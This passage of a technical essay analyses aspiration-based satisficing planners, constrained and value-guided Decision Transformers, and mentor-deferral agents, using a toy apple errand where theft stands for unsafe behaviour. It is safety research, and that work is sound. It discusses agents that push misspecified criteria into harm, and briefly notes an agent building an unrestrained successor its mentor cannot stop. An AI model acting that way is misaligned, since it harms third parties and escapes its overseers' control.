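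Rescaling at step 1 instead of clipping would add needless chance. With rescaling, an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days, and wants one in total, would toss a coin each day. Half the time it would end up with none or two, whereas with clipping it would always get exactly one.

The algorithm finds the honest plan from the first section when applied to the errand. The market's interval runs from 2.7 to 5.4 and the orchard's contains only 3, so both actions get an aspiration of 3, which is 1/9 of the way up the market's interval. If the agent chooses the market and finds it open, its aspiration becomes $3\tfrac{1}{3}$ and it buys six apples with probability 1/9. But the orchard also satisfies step 2, and nothing in the algorithm so far favours either action.

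A Decision Transformer subtracts the reward just received from its target return. An agent that did this would still have a target of three apples when it reached an open market, and it would average 2.7. Rescaling raises the aspiration on good days to compensate for the bad ones.

### Why the average comes out right

According to the theorem about this algorithm, the expected return equals the initial aspiration if the world model predicts the transition probabilities correctly and that aspiration lies in the initial feasibility interval. This holds whichever under-achieving and over-achieving actions the agent picks.

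The proof works backwards. When the episode is over, the only feasible aspiration is zero, and the agent collects zero. Now assume that the agent meets its aspiration on average from every state that could come next. After taking action $a$, it uses the same fraction $\lambda$ whatever happens, so its expected return is

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Bigl[\delta+\underline V(s')+\lambda\bigl(\overline V(s')-\underline V(s')\bigr)\Bigr]=\underline Q(s,a)+\lambda\bigl(\overline Q(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a)\bigr)=E(s,a).$$

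The first equality holds because averaging the lower ends over all outcomes gives the lower end for the action, and likewise for the upper ends. The second holds by the definition of $\lambda$. So the agent meets the aspiration of each action. Since step 3 mixes two actions in proportions that average to $E(s)$, the agent also meets the aspiration of the state. Repeating this argument backward, one step at a time, extends the result to the starting state.

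The first equality depends on the true probabilities. If the market were open on only half the days but the model's probability were still 0.9, the agent would average 1.67 apples, while its calculation would still give 3.

Heitzig extended the algorithm from a single value to an interval, such as 2.9 to 3.1. Each action then gets an interval of aspirations no wider than the current one, which keeps every mixture inside the range. He argues that hitting a value exactly requires unusually precise policies, and that unusual policies are more likely to be dangerous. An interval may also reach up to the highest feasible value, as in "at least three". Even then, Dima and colleagues note that their version of the algorithm can narrow the interval during the episode, so the agent avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

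### Variance

The theorem leaves the choice of $a^-$ and $a^+$ free, so the planner can use the secondary criterion to make it. Somebody who needs apples every week will usually prefer a steady supply, so an obvious criterion is the variance of the return, or how widely the outcomes scatter around their average.

A cheap approximation looks one step ahead. Heitzig scores each action by

$$\frac{\bigl(E(s,a)-E(s)\bigr)^2}{\bigl(\overline V(s)-\underline V(s)\bigr)^2},$$

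which is zero when the action's aspiration equals the current one. In the example with public transport, this score favours public transport, whose aspiration is exactly 2.5. But that plan has a variance of 4.25, since the agent comes home with nothing a third of the time, while mixing walking with staying at home has a variance of only 1.25. (Tossing a coin between the maximizer and the minimizer gives 8.75.) The score counts the chance that the agent adds by mixing actions and misses the chance that comes from the world.

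Dima and colleagues therefore calculate the variance recursively. Suppose an agent receives $\delta$ now and $T$ later. The square of its return is $\delta^2+2\delta T+T^2$, so the average squared return $M$ follows from quantities at the next step:

$$M(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta^2+2\,\delta\,V(s')+M(s')\bigr],\qquad \operatorname{Var}(s,a)=M(s,a)-Q(s,a)^2$$

Here $V(s')$ and $Q(s,a)$ are expected returns under the policy the agent will actually follow, and $M(s')$ is the average of $M$ over the actions the agent will take in $s'$. When several quantities are measured, the squares are replaced by squared vector lengths.

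For the market plan in the errand, the average squared return on an open day is $\tfrac{8}{9}\times 9+\tfrac{1}{9}\times 36=12$. The market is open with probability 0.9, so $M$ at home is $0.9\times 12=10.8$ and the variance is $10.8-3^2=1.8$. The orchard always yields three apples, so its variance is zero.

This calculation requires knowing how the agent will act later, but the basic algorithm only draws one action at a time. Dima and colleagues give a version that calculates the probabilities of all the actions first.

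### Disorder and distance

Dima and colleagues list variance as a performance criterion. One of the safety criteria they propose is the disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent tried to make it so. It is meant to keep the agent out of positions where a malfunction could do a lot of damage.

The measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy, which is zero when only one future is possible and grows as more futures become comparably likely. The highest entropy that an agent could cause follows from

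$$H(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[-\log P(s'\mid s,a)+H(s')\bigr],\qquad H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)},$$

with $H=0$ at the end. The second equation comes from finding the action probabilities that maximize the entropy, which turn out to be proportional to $e^{H(s,a)}$. A state with many actions open to the agent, each leading to many possible futures, gets a high value. (The recursion counts the agent's choices as well as the states, so it equals the entropy of the states alone only if every action leaves a distinct trace in them.)

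In the errand, the orchard has a disordering potential of zero because only one thing can happen there. The market has a disordering potential of 0.95. Whether it is open or closed contributes 0.33, and whether the agent buys three or six apples on an open day contributes $0.9\times\log 2=0.62$. This criterion therefore also favours the orchard.

Heitzig also sketches a measure of impact, the terminal-state distance. It is the expected distance $d$ between the state in which the episode ends and the state $s_0$ in which it began:

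$$D(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\times\begin{cases}d(s',s_0)&\text{if } s' \text{ ends the episode}\\ \mathbb{E}_{a'}\,D(s',a')&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The result depends on how the designer defines distance. If it counts only the apples in the agent's own kitchen, the market and the orchard both score 3 on average. If it also counts the apples missing from the merchant's stall and the neighbour's trees, both score 6. If it counts money as well, at one coin per apple, the market's score rises to 12, because the agent has on average three fewer coins and the merchant three more. The orchard still scores 6, so an honest purchase has twice the measured impact of a theft.

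Heitzig promised a fuller study of such farsighted criteria, but as of November 2025 it was not among the five posts in the sequence *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024).

To keep the planner out of the orchard, a criterion has to count the fruit missing from the neighbour's trees but not the fruit missing from the merchant's stall. The difference is that the merchant agreed to the exchange, which is a fact about norms. This is a problem for the hypothesis that useful safety criteria are largely independent of what people value. A defender could reply that petty theft is the wrong test, because generic criteria target agents that could alter the world drastically, and a trip for apples can't do that. The reply seems fair, but it means that generic criteria cover only part of what the travellers in the log knew.

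### The soft minimum

Once the designer has a criterion, the simplest thing would be to pick the option that scores lowest. Dima and colleagues advise against this and suggest a soft minimum, which chooses each action with probability

$$\pi(a)\propto\exp\Bigl(-\beta\sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j(a)\Bigr).$$

Each $g_j$ is one criterion, $\alpha_j$ is its weight, and $\beta$ controls how strictly the agent minimizes. At $\beta=0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows its choice approaches the strict minimum.

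Their main reason is that strictly minimizing a criterion is still optimization. Even a loss that combines every criterion anyone has thought of may omit something, and the agent would then push another misspecified objective to its extreme. They add, by analogy with quantilizers, that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Heitzig also argues, on practical grounds, that strictly minimizing one criterion, such as the one-step score for variance, may leave too few actions to apply the other criteria to.

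The claim about random actions holds when harmful options are rare among the adequate ones. But in the errand, one of the two adequate options is theft, so an agent that picks at random steals half the time. The table shows what happens when the agent chooses by a criterion instead.

| Criterion | Loss of market | Loss of orchard | Thefts, strict minimum | Thefts, soft minimum with $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
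| Variance of the return | 1.8 | 0 | 100% | 86% |
| Disordering potential | 0.95 | 0 | 100% | 72% |
| Neighbour's missing fruit | 0 | 3 | 0% | 5% |
| Variance plus missing fruit | 1.8 | 3 | 0% | 23% |

An agent that strictly minimizes variance steals on every trip. The soft minimum reduces the theft rate to $1/(1+e^{-1.8})$, or about 86%, which is still far worse than the travellers' 5% in the log. Strictly minimizing the neighbour's missing fruit instead eliminates theft, and the agent still averages exactly three apples. No model that reproduces the log can do both. With this criterion, the soft minimum does worse than strict minimization because it leaves a 5% chance of stealing, which the designer has correctly marked as bad.

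Softness limits the harm a bad criterion can do, but it also makes a good criterion less effective. How much to use depends on how far the designer trusts the criterion, and it is hard for designers to judge their own criteria.

The percentages also depend on units because, as Dima and colleagues mention, variance changes when the user measures the quantity on another scale. If the user counted apples in lots of three instead of singly, the variance of the market plan would be 0.2, and an agent using the same soft minimum would steal on 55% of trips. Heitzig suggests setting $\beta$ automatically by dividing a fixed number $\eta$ by the gap between the highest and lowest loss. This removes the dependence on units, but it also fixes the odds of the worst option. With $\eta=1$ and missing fruit as the criterion, the agent would steal on 27% of trips, even if each theft took all the fruit in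 the orchard.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes the opposite view and puts the agent's objectives in a fixed order. The agent first waits for the human and sends only truthful messages, then strictly minimises a penalty on impact, and pursues its task only as far as those objectives allow. A policy that sometimes accepts more impact than necessary ranks below one that never does. In the errand, this ordering would either rule out theft completely or require it every time, depending on whether the penalty included the neighbour's fruit.

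Heitzig describes a compromise that suits the errand better than either. The agent filters by the first criterion, keeping only the options whose loss falls within, say, the lowest tenth of the range. It may filter again by other criteria, and it applies the soft minimum only to the last criterion. Filtering by missing fruit removes the orchard option, so the agent then chooses only among harmless options.

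He also considers formulas that limit how far a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. At the extreme, only the worst score counts. That wouldn't help here if the designer scales each loss so that the worse option scores 1, because the two options would tie, with the market scoring 1 for variance and the orchard scoring 1 for missing fruit.

### Several quantities at once

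A designer who knows about the neighbour's fruit can also include it in the goal instead of the criterion. Dima and colleagues generalize the algorithm to $d$ measured quantities. The user specifies an aspiration set, a convex region that must contain the expected totals. In their example, the goal is to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mixture, for at most one euro each.

In the errand, the feasible combinations of expected apples and expected fruits missing from the orchard form a triangle with corners at (2.7, 0) for an agent that always buys three, (5.4, 0) for one that always buys six, and (3, 3) for one that always steals. Asking for the point (3, 0) rules out stealing, while asking for three apples with at most 0.15 missing fruits allows theft on up to 5% of trips. Because the limit on theft is part of the goal, the theorem covers it and no soft minimum can weaken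 it. A user can also set an upper limit on the probability of any other event that the world model represents.

In larger worlds the feasible region may have very many corners, so Dima and colleagues avoid calculating all of it. They pick $d+1$ reference policies whose expected totals surround a point of the aspiration set, and work inside the reference simplex, the shape with these totals as its corners. The simplex is an interval for one quantity, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. They prove that the reference policies can always be deterministic and without memory. Mixing these policies can attain every point inside the simplex, so the guarantee still holds.

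At each step, the agent uses the secondary criterion to pick one candidate from all available actions. It also picks one candidate in the direction of each corner, to counteract the first if necessary. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the current aspiration set towards that action's simplex and shrinks the copy until it fits. It then uses linear programming to find probabilities that keep the overall mixture inside the aspiration set while giving the first candidate as much weight as possible. With a single quantity, this amounts to mixing the preferred action with just enough of one that moves the quantity in the opposite direction.

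The planner needs a moderate amount of computation. Preparation time is proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. The time for choosing an action grows in proportion to the number of actions and, if the aspiration set is a simplex, with the fourth power of $d$. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long the search for reference policies takes. In their simulations, with 1,000 random tree-shaped worlds for each $d$ from 1 to 8, the search took fewer than $2d+1$ attempts on average.

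For tasks too large to plan in one piece, *Outlook: dealing with complexity* (Heitzig et al., 2024) sketches a plan for later work in which the agent would split a task into subtasks. An upper level of the hierarchy could then pass each subtask to a lower level as an aspiration set.

### What the planner needs to know

The guarantee needs a world model with accurate numbers, and these are hard to learn. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023), a report on a two-month internship under Heitzig, describes an early attempt. The project adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns from experience how much return to expect from each action. An agent that rescales its aspirations needs these estimates to be close to the true values because it uses them to calculate where its aspiration lies in the feasible range, whereas an ordinary maximizer only needs the best action to have the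 highest estimate.

The agents did well in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with uncertain rewards, but fell short in more complex settings. In one typical failure, the agent at first underestimated how much reward was available. It therefore started each episode with the highest-reward actions and overshot its target, and later in training it learned to avoid reward towards the end of the episode. In one version, subtracting the rewards received worked better than rescaling after 100,000 training steps. After a million steps the estimates had improved, and rescaling matched subtraction in the bandit problem and in a small boat race, but it still did poorly in an empty grid room.

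Heitzig then switched from learning to planning with a given world model, which worked much better but left aside how to obtain the model. Dima and colleagues report preliminary signs that learning can work for a single quantity. They note that criteria such as the disordering potential would require the agent to learn the transition probabilities too.

The world model also has to represent whatever the criterion measures. If the errand's model records only the number of apples in the kitchen, buying three apples and stealing three lead to the same final state, and no criterion based on that state can distinguish them. The designer therefore has to account for stealing the neighbour's fruit in both the model and the criterion.

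Even with a sound criterion, the algorithm can leave too little freedom to apply it. In the variant where an agent that finds the market closed can walk on to the orchard, the highest feasible return on a closed day is now 3, and the market's interval runs from 2.7 to 5.7. A target of three apples lies a tenth of the way up this interval, so on a closed day the agent has an aspiration of 0.3 apples. It can meet this only by raiding the orchard with probability 0.1, whatever its criterion. It still steals on 1% of all trips, though this is much better than the 15% of the model trained on the log. The designer can fix this by calculating the intervals from reference policies that stay out of the orchard, or by adding missing fruit to the goal.

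The choice of reference policies and candidate actions therefore matters as much as the criterion. In a comment on the post by Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, a reader suggested drawing the policies to combine from some "mostly safe" distribution, because those closest to the target might involve optimizing for exactly that target. The reply was in agreement but gave no source for such a distribution. However, Dima and colleagues' safety criteria include closeness to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people doing similar tasks.

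## The case for combining the two rules

If a planner's criteria include closeness to a default policy, its loss has a term that measures distance from recorded behaviour. A return-conditioned model already minimizes a term of this kind, at least when the environment is deterministic.

### What the data rule minimizes

The measure of closeness is KL divergence. Let $p(\tau)$ be the frequency of trajectory $\tau$ in the log, and $P(\tau)$ its probability under some other distribution. The divergence of $P$ from $p$ is

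$$D(P\,\|\,p)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{p(\tau)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and infinite if $P$ includes any trajectory that never occurs in the log.

Suppose that $P$ always hits the target. Let $E$ be the set of trajectories that do so and $q$ their share of the log. For every trajectory in $E$, $p(\tau)=q\,p(\tau\mid E)$, so

$$D(P\,\|\,p)=\sum_{\tau\in E}P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{q\,p(\tau\mid E)}=D\bigl(P\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid E)\bigr)-\log q.$$

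The last term is the same for every $P$, and the first is zero only when $P$ equals $p(\cdot\mid E)$. So among all distributions that always hit the target, the log restricted to its successful trips has the smallest divergence from the whole log, $-\log q$. For three apples, that is $-\log 0.905$, or about 0.10.

A designer who trains a model on the log and requests three apples has therefore chosen a criterion, even if nobody wrote it down. The criterion is to depart as little as possible from what the travellers did while getting three apples every time.

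Chance can make that distribution unattainable. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's outcome probabilities, and a policy controls only the action probabilities. Every traveller in the restricted log who went to the market found it open, which no policy can guarantee. A return-conditioned model copies the restricted log's actions, so it steals on 5.52% of trips, but 9.4% of trips still end with no apples. Only a policy of always stealing guarantees exactly three apples. Its divergence from the log is $\log 20$, or about 3.0, which is 30 times the unattainable minimum.

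### Trading return against divergence

The hard restriction to successful trajectories has a softer relative, the option that made Marks nervous. It keeps every trajectory but multiplies its frequency by the exponential of its return:

$$P^*(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of divergence gives, for any $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[R]-D(P\,\|\,p)=\log Z-D(P\,\|\,P^*).$$

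The right-hand side is largest when $P=P^*$, so weighting by $e^R$ is the same as maximizing expected return minus divergence from the data. A return-conditioned model can produce $P^*$ if it also predicts how common each return is. A program first draws a return with probability proportional to its frequency times $e^R$, then conditions the model on that return. In the errand, the program would draw a return of three apples 99.5% of the time.

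This is a maximizer with a penalty for leaving the data, and it has no target. Each additional apple multiplies a trajectory's weight by about 2.7, so if the log contained a trip with six apples, that trip would count about 20 times as much as a trip with three. But the identity still holds if $R$ is replaced by any other score. A designer could use $-\beta\,|R-3|$, which gives more weight to trips near three apples and approaches the hard restriction as $\beta$ grows.

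Chance causes trouble here too. A model that weights each first action by the average of $e^R$ over the trips that followed steals on 5.5% of trips, while the policy that maximizes expected return minus divergence steals on 6.6%. They differ because averaging exponentials gives lucky trips too much influence, so the model values the market at 2.90 apples instead of 2.7. This error happens to reduce stealing in the errand, but in the gambling problem of Paster and colleagues the same kind of error would favour the gambles.

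### Closeness to a default policy as a criterion

For a default policy $\pi_0$, Dima and colleagues give each action $a$ in state $s$ the loss

$$g(s,a)=\log\frac{\hat p}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}+\text{the expected divergence from the next state on.}$$

The exact divergence depends on the probability that the agent will take the action, which the planner has not yet computed when it compares candidates. Dima and colleagues therefore use an estimate $\hat p$, such as one divided by the number of candidate actions.

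If the default policy is the travellers' frequencies and the target is exactly three apples on average, the honest plan has an infinite divergence because nobody in the log ever bought six, whereas stealing every time has a divergence of 3.0. The planner can calculate the honest plan, but its criterion rules it out.

A lower minimum helps, because an agent that never buys six then needs fewer thefts to reach it.

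| Lowest acceptable average | Theft rate of the closest policy | Divergence from the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 2.9 | 67% | 1.38 |
| 2.8 | 33% | 0.40 |
| 2.7 | 5% | 0 |

A range of 2.7 to 3.3 would let the planner copy the log, which averages 2.715 apples with 5% theft, but the standard version of the algorithm prevents this. After the agent picks the market, the algorithm shifts a copy of the range to suit the new state, and on an open day the copy runs from 3.03 to 3.63. The agent would then sometimes have to buy six, which again makes the divergence infinite. Dima and colleagues mention a variant for a single quantity that rescales both ends of the range instead, which lets the agent buy three every time.

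The infinite penalty also requires a probability of exactly zero, which a trained network rarely gives any action. If the default policy bought six on one open day in a thousand, the closest policy that averages exactly three apples would steal on 7% of trips instead of all of them. Even at one day in a million, the rate would be only 13%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the probability the network gives an action that never appeared in its training data. Closeness to a learned imitator can fail in other ways too.

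The best argument for combining the rules appears when divergence enters the soft minimum next to another criterion. With both the divergence term's weight and $\beta$ set to 1, and with no later departure from the log, the estimate $\hat p$ cancels and the agent chooses each action with probability

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,\exp\Bigl(-\sum_j\alpha_j\,g_j(a)\Bigr),$$

where the sum covers the remaining criteria. With no other criteria, the agent reproduces the default policy. Each further criterion shifts the agent's choices away from it, in the same way that the soft rule above shifted them by return. For a range of 2.7 to 3.3 in which the agent buys three at the market, the theft rates are as follows.

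| Other criterion | Without the data | With the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| Neighbour's missing fruit | 5% | 0.3% |
| Variance of the return | 69% | 11% |

Combining the rules helps because they make different errors. A good criterion corrects the travellers' mistakes, and the travellers' habits limit the damage from a bad criterion. The travellers in the log steal only rarely, while variance ignores theft altogether. If the log had come from thieves, the data term would also have favoured the wrong policies.

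Low divergence alone only weakly limits theft. The restricted log has a divergence of 0.10 and a theft rate of 5.5%, but a planner free to use any policy within 0.10 of the log could steal on up to 17% of its trips.

### Conditioning on a return and a cost

Designers can also add a criterion to the data rule without building a planner. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must keep the expected total cost below a limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, label each recorded step with both the return and the cost still to come. The user supplies both numbers at the start. According to *CORMA* (2026), the program then subtracts each reward from the return label and each observed cost from the cost label.

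Earlier methods fixed the cost limit before training and penalized the policy's estimated cost. Liu and colleagues object that such a policy needs retraining whenever the limit changes. They also observe that a constant error in estimated reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but a small underestimate of cost can make a policy unsafe because the method compares the estimate with a fixed limit.

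If each theft in the errand has a cost of 1, a model asked for three apples and no thefts imitates only the 855 successful market trips, so it never steals and averages 2.7 apples. This is better than a model given only apple counts, which steals 5.52% of the time. But someone has to recognize and mark the thefts, which the data rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

The label also has a serious flaw in that the model treats it as a target to match rather than a limit. Suppose the user would tolerate one theft and enters a cost of 1. Every trip in the log with three apples and a cost of 1 includes a theft, so the model always steals, although a trip without theft would satisfy the user just as well.

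Liu and colleagues report that simply adding a cost label hardly ensures safety in practice. Among other changes, they had the network output a probability distribution over actions and encouraged some randomness in it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training objective, which encourages the model to match the return and the cost equally. The user, however, wants a high return and only needs the cost to stay under a limit.

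The two labels can also conflict. In the variant of the errand where one traveller found the market closed and walked on to the orchard, a model asked for three apples and no thefts will sometimes face a closed market. No traveller in that situation came home with three apples honestly, so the model has to miss one label or the other, and its training gives it no reason to prefer missing the apples.

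To judge how hard a dataset is, Liu and colleagues compare the best return among trajectories within the cost limit with the best among those at or over it. When the safe trajectories are far ahead, ordinary return-seeking is usually safe anyway. In the errand, honesty lowers the expected return, since the honest trips with three apples depended on an open market, but the comparison misses this because both bests are three apples. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that lucky trajectories can distort their measure, and they assume that some policy can reliably reproduce every trajectory in the data.

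Bai and colleagues prove how far a conditioned model can miss, assuming unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly. Suppose at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded trajectories has exactly the requested return and cost. Suppose also that each step departs from some deterministic rule with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and that the labels fall by each step's reward and cost. Over $H$ steps, the expected return then falls short of the request by at most

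$$C\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2,$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. For 1,000 steps, a one-in-a-million chance of a surprise at each step and coverage of 1%, this comes to $102\,C$, out of a possible return of 1,000. Rare combinations of high return and low cost make $\alpha$ small, and those are the ones that users most want.

Bai and colleagues state the same inequality for cost, where it limits how far the cost can fall below the request. Safety needs a limit on how far the cost can rise above the request. The proof looks symmetric, so such a limit probably holds, but the printed theorem doesn't include it.

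### Adding a penalty to the imitation

Their remedy, RCDT, keeps the two labels and changes the training. The network minimizes

$$-\sum_\tau W_\tau\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid\text{history, labels})\;-\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}[Q]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C].$$

The first term imitates recorded trajectories, giving more weight $W_\tau$ to those that combine a high return with a cost below a reference level. The second favours actions with a high estimated future reward $Q$, and the third penalizes estimated future cost $C$. During training, $\lambda$ rises while the estimated cost exceeds a set level and falls otherwise. The user can still request different limits without retraining.

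The weights are also related to KL divergence. Some Decision Transformers add a penalty for diverging from a policy that imitates the best trajectories. Bai and colleagues show that, when the network predicts a normal distribution of fixed width, this penalty has the same effect as counting each of those trajectories $1+\alpha$ times, where $\alpha$ is now the strength of the penalty.

They tested RCDT on DSRL, a collection of recorded behaviour from two sets of simulated robot tasks, SafetyGym and BulletSafetyGym, and a driving simulator, MetaDrive. The robots incur costs for behaviour such as entering hazardous areas or speeding, and the cars for collisions and leaving the road. Each result is an average over three cost limits. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the worst in the data and 1 is the best, and costs are scaled so that 1 is the limit. The last column gives the number of tasks,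 out of 34, with an average cost above 1.

| Method | SafetyGym: return, cost | BulletSafetyGym: return, cost | MetaDrive: return, cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the data | 0.55, 3.40 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 | 27 |
| Imitating only safe trajectories | 0.40, 0.74 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 6 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.55, 1.09 | 0.61, 0.77 | 0.40, 0.95 | 11 |
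| TraC | 0.46, 0.93 | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.53, 0.54 | 4 |
| RCDT | 0.59, 0.95 | 0.63, 0.68 | 0.69, 0.71 | 5 |

Copying the data was unsafe on most tasks, so we can't expect robot datasets to reflect good habits like the travellers' in the errand. The cost label removed more than half of the violations, and RCDT removed about half of the rest while also raising returns. TraC, which sorts trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones and learns to imitate the first and avoid the second, exceeded the limit on one task fewer than RCDT. However, its returns were lower, and it needed separate training for each limit.

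RCDT isn't always safer than the plain cost label. In CarCircle1, where a simulated car follows a circle, its cost was 2.14 times the limit, compared with 1.78 times for the Constrained Decision Transformer. An average over three limits can also hide a violation of the tightest one.

The penalty does seem to contribute. In a hopping task, a version with weighting and value guidance but no cost penalty reached a return of 0.80 at a cost of 0.54, and adding the penalty lowered the cost to 0.45 at the same return. The plain cost label reached a return of 0.61 at a cost of only 0.22, so the full method gained return mostly by incurring more cost while staying within the limit.

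RCDT's safety advantage was clearer when Bai and colleagues removed the 40% of trajectories with the highest returns from the data for HalfCheetah, a running task. Both methods then had a return of 0.86, but RCDT's cost was 0.75, compared with 1.64 for the Constrained Decision Transformer. This is consistent with what the theorem implies about coverage.

### Choosing among the model's suggestions

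In another design, a model trained on the data generates candidate actions and a separate calculation chooses among them. *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this at every step. It uses the model to generate an action for each of several target returns, then to predict five more steps for each candidate. A learned value function estimates the future reward along each predicted path, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest total. The value function also gives more weight during training to recorded actions that turned out better than expected.

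Zheng and colleagues compared versions with and without the selection step on five tasks from D4RL, a standard set of recorded behaviour. The selection step raised scores on all five, including from 95.6 to 98.3 in a hopping task and from 40.5 to 60.3 in a maze. They also proved that the policy that best satisfies their training objective gives no probability to actions that never occur in the data. The proof applies to that ideal policy, which a trained network only approximates.

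These experiments did not measure safety, which the same method can improve or worsen. Suppose a program samples the errand's model ten times for an action that brings three apples, and the agent takes the suggestion with the highest expected yield. It goes to the orchard if at least one of the ten suggestions does, which happens on 43% of trips. If the agent instead takes the suggestion that leaves the fewest fruits missing, it steals from the orchard only when all ten suggestions do, less than once in a trillion trips. Choosing among ten suggestions can make an action at most ten times as likely as it is in the model, in line with the $1/q$ bound, so the data still limit the effect of a bad criterion on a single decision. A good criterion can prevent nearly all the theft, provided the model suggests an honest option often enough.

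### Deferring to a mentor

A planner can also hand over control when it has too little experience to go on. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward across every environment a computer program could produce, giving simpler ones more weight. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large loss, $-L$, possible. After a long run of good rewards, it would risk that loss for little gain by trying anything new.

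The agent also has one or more trusted mentors, who may be people or other programs. A mentor takes over in two cases:

- If the agent's expected future reward drops to $-1$ or below, a mentor chooses the next action.
- At random moments, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, a randomly selected mentor takes over for a stretch of steps. These stretches grow slowly longer.

The first theorem, on capability, assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers and that no real reward is negative. It compares the agent with the best mentor among those that have at least a fixed chance of selection. Over $T$ steps, the expected sum of the agent's squared shortfalls grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The average shortfall therefore shrinks towards zero, even though the agent consults mentors less and less often.

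The second theorem concerns safety and requires the mixture of all computable environments that AIXI uses. It measures a moment's novelty by the chance that a random program, reading the history as it happens, would stop at exactly that moment. This chance is high for moments that a short program can pick out. If it is at least $C/(L+1)$, for a constant $C$, the optimizing part of the agent does not act, and that part never takes an action that would lead to such a moment.

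Ebtekar and Cohen derive a more practical statement from this. Let $E$ be any event that a program can detect, and $K(E)$ the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C'}$$

for another constant $C'$, the optimizing part never triggers $E$ before a mentor has. This works because the agent always considers a world that behaves normally until $E$ happens and then pays $-L$ forever. As long as $E$ has never happened, no experience counts against that world, and a simple $E$ gives it a short description and so a noticeable weight. With $L$ large enough, the possibility drags the expected reward after $E$ below $-1$.

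If the errand's mentors never enter the orchard, the agent won't be the first to do so. Nobody has to penalize theft, or even think of it. A mentor only needs to know a safe action. But the travellers in the log would make poor mentors, because they steal on one trip in twenty. The guarantee for an event weakens each time the event occurs, and after enough thefts by mentors it no longer prevents the agent from stealing. The agent also won't be the first to buy six apples, because it doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad.

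A larger $L$ improves safety but weakens the capability bound. Each additional bit needed to describe an event doubles the $L$ required to rule it out, while the capability bound contains the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$. The squared shortfall can't exceed 1 per step anyway, so even with $L$ at 10 the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 380 million steps. The agent may do much better than its bound, but no experiment has tested it, and no computer can run it as defined. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

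Their agent maximizes reward and has no target return. Replacing it with an aspiration-based planner would require an added check as well as a new goal, because the proof that the agent avoids novel actions relies on its always taking the action it values most. If that action's value is above $-1$, the action cannot lead to a novel moment. A planner that accepts lower-valued actions might pick one whose value is below $-1$, so the program would have to check each candidate action's value against that threshold before the agent could take it.

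## Whether the training data can stand for safe behaviour

A return-conditioned model learns its good behaviour from its training data. For this to work, the recorded behaviour must be acceptable on average, the target return must occur often enough in the data, and the network must learn the recorded behaviour faithfully. If any one of these conditions fails, the agent can be harmful.

### A log with more thefts

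Suppose the errand log recorded 500 trips to the market and 500 to the orchard. The market is open nine days in ten, so 450 of the market trips and all 500 orchard trips bring home three apples. A model told to get three apples now steals on 500/950, or 52.6%, of its trips, up from 5.52% before. The $1/q$ bound still holds, but the limit it sets on theft is also 52.6%.

Anyone who compared the two models by their returns would choose this one, which learned from thieves. It averages 2.86 apples, compared with 2.72 for the model trained on the original log, and it brings back exactly three apples on 95% of trips, compared with 91%.

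Combining the data with a criterion also helps less when the log is altered. The altered log isn't weighted toward either the market or the orchard, so staying close to it can't offset a bad criterion. An agent that weighs both variance and closeness to the altered log steals on 69% of trips, the same rate as with no data, compared with 11% with the original log.

A designer could inspect a sample of trips, but would notice a problem only if they could recognize theft. Without inspection, the designer needs another reason to trust the demonstrators, such as knowing who they were and whether anyone was watching them. For many datasets the designer has no such reason, and the robot recordings that Bai and colleagues used were mostly unsafe to copy.

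### Demonstrators who knew more than the model

A model can learn to steal even from a log that contains no thefts. Suppose the neighbour invites people to pick apples on one day in twenty by hanging a sign on the gate, and travellers go to the orchard on exactly those days. Because the log doesn't record the sign, it looks the same as the original, with 950 trips to the market and 50 to the orchard, even though all 50 are honest.

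The model learns to visit the orchard on 5.52% of trips, whether or not the sign is up. On 95% of those visits nobody has invited it, so it steals on about 5.2% of its trips. Yet the bound appears to rule out theft, because the travellers' average cost was zero and multiplying it by $1/q$ still gives zero.

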